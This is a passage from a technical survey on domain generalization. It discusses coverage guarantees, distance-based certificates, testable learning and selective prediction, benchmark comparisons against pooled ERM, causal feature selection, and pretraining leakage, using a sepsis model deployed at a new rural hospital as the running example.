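Duchi and colleagues also give a version that needs no separate calibration hospitals. It leaves out each hospital in turn, trains a model on the rest, and measures that model's errors at the hospital left out. It then builds an interval around the lowest and highest of the models' predictions. In their experiments on neurochemical sensing and species classification, this version tended to give smaller prediction sets when there were few training domains, while the simpler method did better when there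 were many.

A few diagnosed patients from the target hospital can make the prediction sets more specific. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of these patients to adjust the predictions to the new hospital and the rest for calibration, and still guarantees average coverage of $1-\alpha$. The proof requires the number of records at each source hospital to be unrelated to what its patients are like. This may not hold in the rural case, since small hospitals may differ systematically from large ones.

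### What robust sets cost

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a set containing both answers doesn't help the doctor, so coverage guarantees are useful only if most sets are small. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, therefore look for the smallest sets that meet a coverage goal in nearly every domain. The goal applies to each label separately, so with a target of 90%, the sets must include "sepsis" for at least 90% of septic patients and "no sepsis" for at least 90% of the others. A model that never predicts sepsis fails even where sepsis is so rare that the model's error is only 2%, because it covers none of the septic patients.

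They measure the complexity of a class of set predictors by a number $d^*$, which is like the domain shattering dimension of Dwork and colleagues but has no margin between success and failure. If $d^*$ is finite, on the order of $(d^* + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ random source domains are enough to estimate, for every predictor, the share of domains on which it fails to within $\varepsilon$. For linear predictors, $d^*$ is at most twice the number of labels with a single measurement and infinite with two or more.

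That result sounds worse than it is. A domain counts as a failure here if coverage falls even slightly short, and a margin is enough to keep the dimension finite for linear rules. Without one, Tsibulsky and colleagues need an assumption about the domains instead. They suppose that patients with a given label follow a Gaussian distribution at each hospital, whose shape is the same everywhere apart from its centre and overall scale. For $d$ measurements and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels, a linear predictor that meets the goal at every source then fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new domains if the number of sources is of order

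$$\frac{|\mathcal{Y}|^2\,(d + \log(|\mathcal{Y}|/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ten measurements, two labels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 5,500 hospitals, ignoring constants. The result also assumes unlimited patients at each hospital. Labelled source data can show that the Gaussian assumption is false for the sources, but can't show that it is true for the rural hospital.

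Their experiments compared two practical methods with an ordinary network trained by pooled ERM. Robust conformal prediction finds a threshold for each label at each source domain and includes a label if its score passes any of them. SET-COVER trains the network itself to produce small sets, and increases the penalty for a source domain and label whenever coverage there falls short. The table gives the share of unseen domains where coverage reached 90% for every label, with the typical number of labels per set in brackets:

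| Data set | A domain is | Pooled ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (tumour scans) | a patient | 63% (1) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| FMoW (satellite images) | a region in one year | 8% (1) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | a camera location | 71% (1) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

Camelyon has only two labels, so an average set size of 1.79 means the method gave both labels for at least 79% of images. SET-COVER's sets were much smaller, but it missed the goal on more than a quarter of domains. Both methods set their thresholds or weights using the domains the network was trained on, so the conformal theorems for new hospitals do not apply to them. The Camelyon images come from 43 patients at five hospitals. An unseen patient may well have come from a hospital in the training data, so the 93% is not evidence about new hospitals.

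### A bound for every target within a stated distance

A different kind of certificate needs no test hospitals. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound a model's error on every distribution within a given Hellinger distance of the one that supplied the labelled test data. The Hellinger distance between distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ is

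$$H = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \int \big(\sqrt{p(z)}-\sqrt{q(z)}\big)^2\,dz}.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same record. Here $z$ is a patient's measurements together with the diagnosis, so a change in how the measurements relate to the diagnosis also counts towards the distance.

The proof is geometric. The square root of a density behaves like an arrow of length 1, and the Hellinger distance fixes the angle $\varphi$ between two such arrows. The model's error fixes a second angle $\theta$, between the source's arrow and the directions that correspond to correct predictions. Moving to a target at distance $\rho$ can at worst add the angles together, so

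$$\text{err}_{D'}(h) \leq \sin^2(\theta+\varphi), \qquad \sin^2\theta = \text{err}_D(h), \quad \cos\varphi = 1-\rho^2,$$

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. Weber and colleagues write the same bound without angles. If the source error is 4%, the bound is 11% at a distance of 0.1, 22% at 0.2 and 64% at 0.5.

The calculation uses only the model's error on labelled source data and the distance $\rho$. For other bounded losses, it uses the mean and variance of the loss instead of the error. It treats the model as a black box, whereas certificates based on the Wasserstein distance usually require a smooth network and become very weak for large networks. Weber and colleagues also give a version that accounts for a finite sample, which they used to compute informative certificates for a large image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

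A distance of 0.1 is slightly larger than the shift caused by a rise in sepsis incidence from 2.2% to 7.1%, the range among the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. If nothing else changes, that rise gives a distance of 0.085. A model with a 4% error at a hospital with the lower incidence then has a certified error of at most 10.0% at one with the higher incidence. Knowing that only the incidence changed gives a slightly tighter bound of 8.8%, which is reached if the model misses every case of sepsis. The certificate is higher because it also covers every other shift of the same size. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for image and text data sets. The certificates held, but the actual losses were usually well below them.

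New equipment can increase the distance quickly. If 2% of rural patients have a kind of record that no source produces, the distance is already 0.1. If the rural analyser appears in every record and no source has one, the distance is 1 and the certificate gives no protection, even if the analyser doesn't affect any patient's diagnosis.

The user has to supply $\rho$. Under covariate shift, unlabelled rural records could in principle be enough to estimate it, but Weber and colleagues call estimating such distances from realistic data "largely an open problem". Without covariate shift, the estimate would also need rural diagnoses. So the certificate is most useful for statements like "this model tolerates a shift of up to 0.1", which someone who knows the hospital can then judge. Ye, Zhu and colleagues use "certifiable" in a much narrower sense in *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.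 They certify that a prediction stays the same under small changes to the network's representation of one input, which does not bound the error at a new hospital.

### Accepting or rejecting a hospital from its unlabelled records

Unlabelled target records cannot guarantee a low error in general, but they can help a learner decide when to refuse. This is the idea of testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). The learner receives labelled source records and unlabelled target records. It either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a predictor. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

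- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the predictor's error on the target is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by rejecting every hospital. In the basic version, one rule from the hypothesis class labels every patient at both the source and target hospitals, and the source inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. The target inputs can follow any distribution.

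For example, suppose two measurements have a standard Gaussian distribution at the source, and the true rule separates septic from healthy patients by a line through the origin. The source data determine the line's direction to within one degree. The learned line can then misclassify only patients in two wedges of two degrees each, which contain 1.1% of source patients. If 2% of rural patients fall in the wedges, the model's error there is at most 2%, no matter how unusual the other patients' measurements are. If 30% do, the learner should reject the hospital.

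For richer rules, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are the averages of single measurements, products of two measurements, and so on up to some degree. The learner rejects if any target moment differs noticeably from the matching source moment. Otherwise it fits a polynomial $p$ to the source labels and predicts with the sign of $p$.

To see why this is sound, suppose that the true rule $f$ lies between two polynomials, $p_{\text{down}} \leq f \leq p_{\text{up}}$, whose squared difference is small on average at the source. This squared difference is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the source and target moments match, $p_{\text{down}}$ and $p_{\text{up}}$ are also close to each other at the target, and $p$ is as close to them there as at the source. Since $f$ lies between them, $p$ must also be close to $f$ at the target, even though no target labels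 were used.

The degree of the polynomials determines the running time. For $d$ measurements, the 2023 results include:

| Rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules through the origin | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All linear rules, without label noise | Gaussian | $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ |
| All linear rules, with label noise | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no answers | $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
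| Alerts that require $\ell$ linear conditions | Gaussian, or uniform yes-or-no answers | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no answers | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |

These are efficient in theory, but not always in practice. With $d = 20$ measurements and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ is about $10^{130}$. For some classes, no algorithm is efficient. Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm for monotone rules, where an extra risk factor never turns an alert off, needs time exponential in $d$, although ordinary learning of the same rules is much faster.

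Later work extended the list. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) improves the algorithms for several linear conditions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) covers neural networks of any constant depth and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units.

Completeness is a weak guarantee, because two real hospitals never have exactly the same distribution. Moment tests can be far too strict about this. Suppose that one of 10,000 rural records contains a typing error that puts a reading 100 standard deviations from the mean. The error adds 10,000 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian, so the learner rejects the whole hospital. The learner in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) removes such outliers first and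 accepts whenever the total variation distance between the two input distributions is at most of order $\varepsilon$.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) goes further for some classes of rules. Its test compares the trained model only with rules that could plausibly be the true one, as in the example with wedges, whereas the divergence in domain adaptation compares all pairs of rules. For rules made of several linear conditions, the test accepts any target that is neither too spread out nor too concentrated near the model's boundary. Training and testing are separate steps, and testing takes only polynomial time, so a developer could do the computationally heavier training and leave the test to the rural hospital.

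The source distribution is a bigger obstacle for domain generalization. Merged data from several hospitals with different averages are not Gaussian, even if each hospital's data are. The developer can test the Gaussian assumption on source data, but cannot simply drop it. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that an efficient method for linear rules on arbitrary source distributions would solve a long-standing problem that most theorists consider intractable. They get around this by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target. For sepsis, that would mean asking doctors to diagnose invented patients.

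The certificate also depends on the labels. If no rule in the class is perfect at both hospitals, the guaranteed error becomes a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is again the lowest total error of any one rule on source and target. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable, and the 2024 tests reduce the constant to nearly 1. Passing the test is evidence only about the measurements. In the earlier case of matching measurements and reversed diagnoses, completeness would require the learner to accept, even though its model could be wrong about every patient.

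### Rejecting individual patients

Turning away a whole hospital because of some unusual patients is wasteful. In selective prediction, the model answers for some patients and abstains for others. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for arbitrary source and target inputs. From labelled source records and unlabelled target records, their learner outputs a predictor $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to use it, such that with high probability

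$$\Pr_{D}[x \notin S] + \Pr_{D'}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the share of source patients the model would reject, and the second is the share of target patients it accepts but misclassifies. The true rule $f$ must belong to the hypothesis class and be the same at both hospitals.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains $h$ on the source data, then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with $h$ on the source data but disagrees with it on many of the target patients not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and searches again. When the search ends, $h$ cannot be wrong about many of the accepted target patients. If it were, the true rule would agree with $h$ on almost all the source data but disagree with it on those patients, so the search would have found the true rule, or another like it, and continued.

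The same reasoning shows how much data is needed. Each round rejects at least a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the target patients, so there are at most about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. With $n$ source records and VC dimension $d$, each round also rejects about $d/n$ of the source patients. Over all rounds, the rejected fraction of source patients is therefore at most about $d/(n\varepsilon)$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning achieves an error of about $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is necessary here. With $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this raises the rate from 0.01% to 1%.

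The only limit on the share of rural patients the model rejects is the total variation distance between the hospitals' inputs plus the rejection rate at the source. In the example with the new analyser, if the class contains both $g$ and the rule $g'$ that reverses it for that analyser, Rejectron rejects every rural patient. Rejecting them all is right given the available evidence, but it doesn't help the hospital. In a handwriting experiment, a variant of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals when the test set contained both.

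The error term can also mislead, because it counts mistakes as a share of all target patients. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a model that answers for only 10% of rural patients could be wrong about half of that 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when it would reject some groups of people much more often than others, and recommend collecting more varied data instead.

Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule is wrong about 1% of patients at both hospitals, no learner can in general guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of 10%, the square root of 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* by Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) gives the sharpest known bound. In this example, the error is at most 11% plus $\varepsilon$ if the learner may reject 20% of source patients, and at most 21% plus $\varepsilon$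 if it may reject only 10%.

Rejectron must repeatedly find the best-fitting rule in the class, which is often intractable. Kalai and Kanade showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) that selective prediction is exactly as hard as learning with noise in only one of the two labels, which is hard even for simple classes. Goel and colleagues found the first efficient algorithms for Gaussian or uniform source inputs. The 2026 filtering method reduced the running time for lists of $s$ alternative alert conditions, each a combination of yes-or-no findings, from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$.

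The 2026 equivalence result shows that rejecting single patients is no harder than rejecting whole hospitals, up to polynomial factors, if the method has to work for every source distribution. A learner that rejects a hospital has in effect detected a difference between that hospital's records and the source's. One can run such a learner repeatedly on smaller and smaller groups of inputs to find the groups that are common at the target and rare at the source, and reject only those patients.

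Abstaining protects against unfamiliar inputs, but not against familiar inputs whose labels have changed. Suppose the rural laboratory switches to a reagent that makes every reading 20% too high, and its patients happen to be healthier, so the recorded measurements look just like those at the source. Rejectron would then accept nearly every patient, and the model would raise too many alerts.

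## Whether the conditions hold in experiments

Experiments are needed to find out how much the relation between inputs and labels changes from one real domain to the next. In a benchmark, researchers can hold out one domain, train a model on the others and compare its predictions with the held-out labels. The results give some idea of which assumptions tend to hold, though they don't prove anything about a particular rural hospital.

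### Comparisons with pooled ERM

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalization, but they had tested them with different networks, data sets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of the best-known ones with pooled ERM under equal conditions. Its software, DomainBed, hides each domain of a data set in turn and trains on the rest. For each method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the one that did best on held-out images from the source domains. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

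The table gives the percentage of correct labels in the hidden domain, averaged over the choice of which domain to hide:

| Data set | What differs between domains | Pooled ERM | Invariant risk minimization | Best of the eight alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit's colour and its label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
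| VLCS | Collection of photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.8 |

A different method came first on almost every data set. Averaged over all seven, the best alternative scored 67.2% and pooled ERM 67.0%. Pooled ERM beat the best published results on four of the data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and varied copies of the training images, and acknowledge that some of the older methods might improve just as much with the same changes.

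The Colored MNIST result is the most informative about the theory because the digit's shape has, by construction, an invariant relation to the label that allows 75% accuracy. Invariant risk minimization still did no better than pooled ERM. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used labels from the hidden domain to choose among the 20 settings, invariant risk minimization reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for pooled ERM. Some of the 20 settings had therefore produced a much better predictor, but selection using the source data did not find it.

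DomainBed can test only average performance. Eastwood and colleagues point out that its five data sets of real images have just four or six domains each, too few to compare methods on their worst domains. Its results therefore provide almost no evidence about high-probability or worst-case guarantees.

Later comparisons with similar networks gave similar results. On Office-Home, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists 60.6% for pooled ERM, 58.0% for invariant risk minimization and 62.4% for CORAL, which aligns the means and covariances of the sources' features.

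Scores have since risen a lot, and at least one method now beats pooled ERM on these data sets. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, started every method from a version of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the web. On the five data sets of real images, the best single method, CLIPood, averaged 78.1%, against 65.5% for pooled ERM.

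CLIPood works by keeping the network close to its pretrained state. Its gain did not come from comparing the sources with each other, since CORAL, which does compare them, scored only 65.0%. The pretrained network scored 71.5% without any training on the sources, so ordinary training with pooled ERM made it worse.

On realistic benchmarks, pooled ERM still frequently outperforms methods that look for invariant relations, according to Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They say this is because the available sources usually don't determine which features are invariant, and because even features that are invariant may predict poorly at a particular target.

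### Model complexity and the choice of settings

Li and colleagues suspected that the methods in DomainBed differ mainly in the complexity of the models they produce, which is the quantity in their Rademacher bound. To test this, they first trained linear classifiers on the output of a fixed network, so that only the penalty on large weights controlled complexity. On all six data sets, the best penalty for a hidden domain was stronger than the best penalty for new images from the source domains. The bound predicts this because it has an extra complexity term for the limited number of domains.

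They then trained small two-layer networks with eight methods, including pooled ERM, and measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights and how far they moved during training. Accuracy on hidden domains varied with complexity in much the same way for all eight methods. Stopping pooled ERM at different points in training produced about the same range of accuracy as the whole set of methods, roughly six percentage points on PACS. A method may therefore score higher than others just because its settings happen to limit the model's complexity more.

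This evidence is a correlation, with only five choices of settings per method. Complexity also can't be the whole explanation, because on Colored MNIST a rule based on colour fails even though it is simpler than one based on shape.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues disagree with DomainBed's findings on how to choose settings. One can test each candidate on held-out images from the training domains, or leave out one source domain at a time and test on that. In DomainBed, testing on held-out images worked better, with an average of 67.0% for pooled ERM against 63.8%, but about four fifths of this difference came from Colored MNIST. With linear classifiers, Li and colleagues found that leaving out whole domains raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on Terra Incognita and from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS, and made little difference on three other data sets. They attribute DomainBed's result to its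 search for settings, arguing that 20 attempts are too few to tune a deep network reliably.

In theory, the second way is better if sources and target are random draws from one population, because a left-out source is then a fair stand-in for the target. On Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label is reversed in one domain, so a left-out source can be a very bad stand-in. The right procedure therefore depends on the same assumption as the guarantee.

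### Predictors restricted to causal features

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features in 16 tabular classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They classified the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A wider group, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly influence the outcome or where the influence runs both ways. For diabetes, they classed education as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect. The sepsis task had 40 features, of which five were causal and 39 were in the wider group.

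They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature did at least as well in the new domain as models with only the causal features, up to sampling error. In seven tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the most common label. Accuracy also dropped significantly more from old to new domains for the causal models than for models with every feature in seven tasks. It dropped less in only one task, where the causal model just predicted the most common label.

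Accuracy in the new domain improved in all five tasks when effects of the outcome were added to the causal features. Models that used only these effects predicted about as well as a constant guess in the old domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Algorithms that search for causes did not support the idea either. Invariant causal prediction selected features as causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Invariant risk minimization and four similar methods did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks with enough training domains.

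To check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain these results, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. No set clearly beat using all the features, except when predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. There, the better sets all left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause.

As Nastl and Hardt say, none of this contradicts the theorems. The study measured performance under the changes that occurred, not the worst possible ones. It also suggests that two of the theorems' conditions often fail, namely that the data include every cause of the outcome and that the mechanism behind the outcome is stable.

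Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three tasks where causal features had done especially badly. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income prediction task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. For many of the other features, this relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded factors had an effect, and they criticize the earlier study for not checking stability before choosing features.

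That criticism is fair if the study is meant to test causal theory, but less so if it is meant to test the practical advice to choose causal features. Someone preparing a model for an unseen hospital can check a feature's stability only across the source domains. If careful researchers with access to the literature choose features that turn out to be unstable, a developer probably will too.

Their simulation shows when the causal predictor should do better than a model with all features. The outcome is $y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ stands for the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. (They call $r$ non-causal, although $y$ depends on it in the equation.) The model with all features was better when $s$ was also 1 at the target, and the causal predictor was better when $s$ was $-1$ there.

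If $r$ is a single feature with variance 1, independent of $x$, and the noise has variance 1, the full model's squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2b^2$ and the causal model's is $1 + s^2b^2$. The causal model therefore has the lower error only if $s$ is below one half, which means $r$ has lost more than half of its strength.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute this to hidden common causes. Suppose that among patients with a high lactate reading, 60% of the frail ones and 20% of the others have sepsis, and nobody records frailty. If a quarter of these patients are frail at one hospital and three quarters at another, their risk of sepsis is 30% at the first and 50% at the second. Suppose also that 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others use a walking aid. The risks at the two hospitals are then 43% and 57% among patients with an aid, and 23% and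 37% among those without one. Taking walking aids into account therefore shrinks the gap between hospitals from 20 percentage points to 14, even though walking aids don't cause sepsis.

Adding such a feature makes the inputs differ more between hospitals but makes their relation to the label more stable. A method that aligns the sources would instead select features that differ less between hospitals. In the 2026 conference slides for *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report accuracies for the three groups of features that Nastl and Hardt defined. In new domains, boosted decision trees reached 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%), so using every feature isn't always best.

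A few labelled records from the target could be enough to choose which features to use. Kostin and colleagues analyse linear regression with a list of candidate feature sets, one of which is right for the target. Up to constants, the learner can find it if every other candidate's squared error at the target is higher by at least log(K)/n, where K is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled target records. With ten candidates, a difference of 0.05 requires about 46 records and a difference of 0.005 about 460. They also prove that no method can reliably do better when the difference is smaller than this threshold, even with unlimited source data. Large shifts create large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the target is very unlike the sources.

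### Benchmarks that cannot reward ignoring a spurious feature

Models that are more accurate on their training domain are often more accurate on others too. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that image classifiers trained on the same kind of data fall along a line when one plots their accuracy on ordinary photographs against their accuracy on drawings. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It matters for tests of invariance because a model that ignores a spurious feature loses accuracy on the sources. If target accuracy rises with source accuracy, such a model must also score lower on the target.

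Suppose an invariant feature is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an independent spurious feature has the same distribution at the source. The invariant feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy in every domain, and the sum of the two gives 92.1% at the source. If the spurious feature's mean at the target is $0.7y$, the sum still gives 88.5%, so a classifier that uses the spurious feature would score higher on a benchmark with this target. The invariant classifier is more accurate only when the mean drops below about $0.41y$. If the mean is $-y$, the sum gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing at random.

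Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derive conditions of this kind under which a data set can test whether a method has removed spurious features. The spurious correlation must reverse in the target domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. They show that benchmarks with such a reversal don't have the strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy.

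A tie between invariant risk minimization and pooled ERM on a benchmark without reversals is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare on a target where a correlation reverses. But testing only on benchmarks with reversals would not show how common reversals are. If most new hospitals resemble the 16 tabular tasks, ignoring informative features will usually reduce accuracy and will help only at the few hospitals where a correlation reverses.

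Some of these exceptions may be in medicine. Nastl and Hardt mention two problems where earlier research suggests that causal methods help: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system.

### Targets between the sources and beyond them

The guarantee for mixtures of sources follows from arithmetic, but experiments can show what happens as targets move away from those mixtures. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained small networks to tell birds from cats in pictures that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees, and tested them at angles from 30 to 150 degrees. As the training set grew, the error fell steadily at small angles, but at large angles it stopped falling and sometimes rose again. Similarly,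 for networks trained on sharp and slightly blurred pictures, more data helped with mild blur but not reliably with heavy blur.

Results on other data sets varied. For handwritten digits, with training at 0 and 30 degrees, the error fell with more data but levelled off at a higher value the further the test angle was from the training angles. In PACS, training on sketches and paintings quickly reduced the error on cartoons.

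Zhang and colleagues interpret these results through the set of mixtures, arguing that more data reliably helps for targets inside it and may not help for targets outside. Their experiments don't really show that division. A mixture of upright pictures and pictures at 60 degrees contains no picture at 30 degrees, so even the easy targets lie outside the set. In another test, networks trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another improved steadily with more data, although the second collection was not a mixture either. The researchers themselves call the size of the shift the main factor, which fits the distance-based bounds better than the mixture theorem.

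This means that developers can't infer from falling error on the sources that more records will help at the target. A wider range of sources may help more. When Zhang and colleagues selected training images to be as different as possible, the networks did better on unseen shifts than with the baseline, especially when the training set was large.

### Target domains hidden in the pretraining data

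Holding out a domain does not test generalization to unseen domains if the network has already learned from that domain. Most networks in these benchmarks start from weights trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet or on pictures from the web. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy comes from this pretraining. They compared training the whole network on the sources with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

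On Office-Home, training only the last layer was better than training the whole network, at 67.9% against 65.5%. On PACS it was slightly better when photographs were the hidden style, at 97.7% against 97.4%, but far worse when sketches were, at 45.9% against 77.1%. The photographs were about half as far from ImageNet as the sketches, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. When pretraining used no labels, training the whole network was better on Office-Home for hidden photographs as well.

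This evidence is indirect, since training on the sources can also damage good features, as it did with CLIP. But it suggests that the score on held-out photographs mostly measures what the network had learned before that training.

A second leak occurs when researchers use the hidden domain's labels to choose settings. Yu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points in four comparisons on two data sets. Gains this small matter because in DomainBed no method's average beat that of pooled ERM by as much as one point. Testing each trained model on three hidden domains instead of one reduced the gain from this leak by 35% to 79%.

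Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the more direct experiment for pretraining on web images. CLIP recognizes objects in drawings, paintings and other renditions surprisingly well, and many researchers took this as proof that it generalizes to new domains. Earlier work removed near-copies of the test pictures from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 11 million other renditions remained in the data.

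The new study trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, used it to build a training set of 57 million photographs, and trained CLIP from scratch on that. It then compared the result with training sets of the same size that included renditions:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
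| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The ratio was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. Even 17.8% may slightly overstate the network's performance, because the researchers set their classifier so that about 98% of the pictures it accepted were photographs, and around a million of the 57 million may therefore not have been.

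Still, the network did learn something general, because the more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions the network needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A little data from the target domain is more useful when there is also a lot of other training data, which is encouraging for a hospital that can supply only a few records.

Teterwak and colleagues found that the presence of similar images in the pretraining data predicts accuracy only weakly. A better predictor is how well the pretrained network already associates an image with the name of its correct label. When they split the test images by this score, CLIPood correctly classified 84.7% of the high-scoring images and 57.1% of the others.

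Some of that drop occurs because the second group is harder regardless of domain. A network trained on all domains, including the target, also fell, from 91.0% to 75.8%. But CLIPood's gap to this upper reference grew from about 6 points to about 19. CLIPood still beat pooled ERM by ten points on the poorly connected images, so the newer methods also help on harder images.

Terra Incognita, the wildlife camera data set, is perhaps the closest of these data sets to the rural hospital, since its domains are places with their own equipment and surroundings. CLIPood reached 58.5% on Terra Incognita, while the network that had also trained on the target location reached 92.4%. Records from a small hospital are unlikely to be on the web, so a high score on sketches is a poor guide to how a model will do at such a hospital.

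Pretraining also affects the certificates that come from testing a finished model at fresh hospitals. A test hospital is not fresh if its records were in the pretraining data, even if the developer never trained on them. A developer who builds on someone else's network may have no way to find out whether those records were included.
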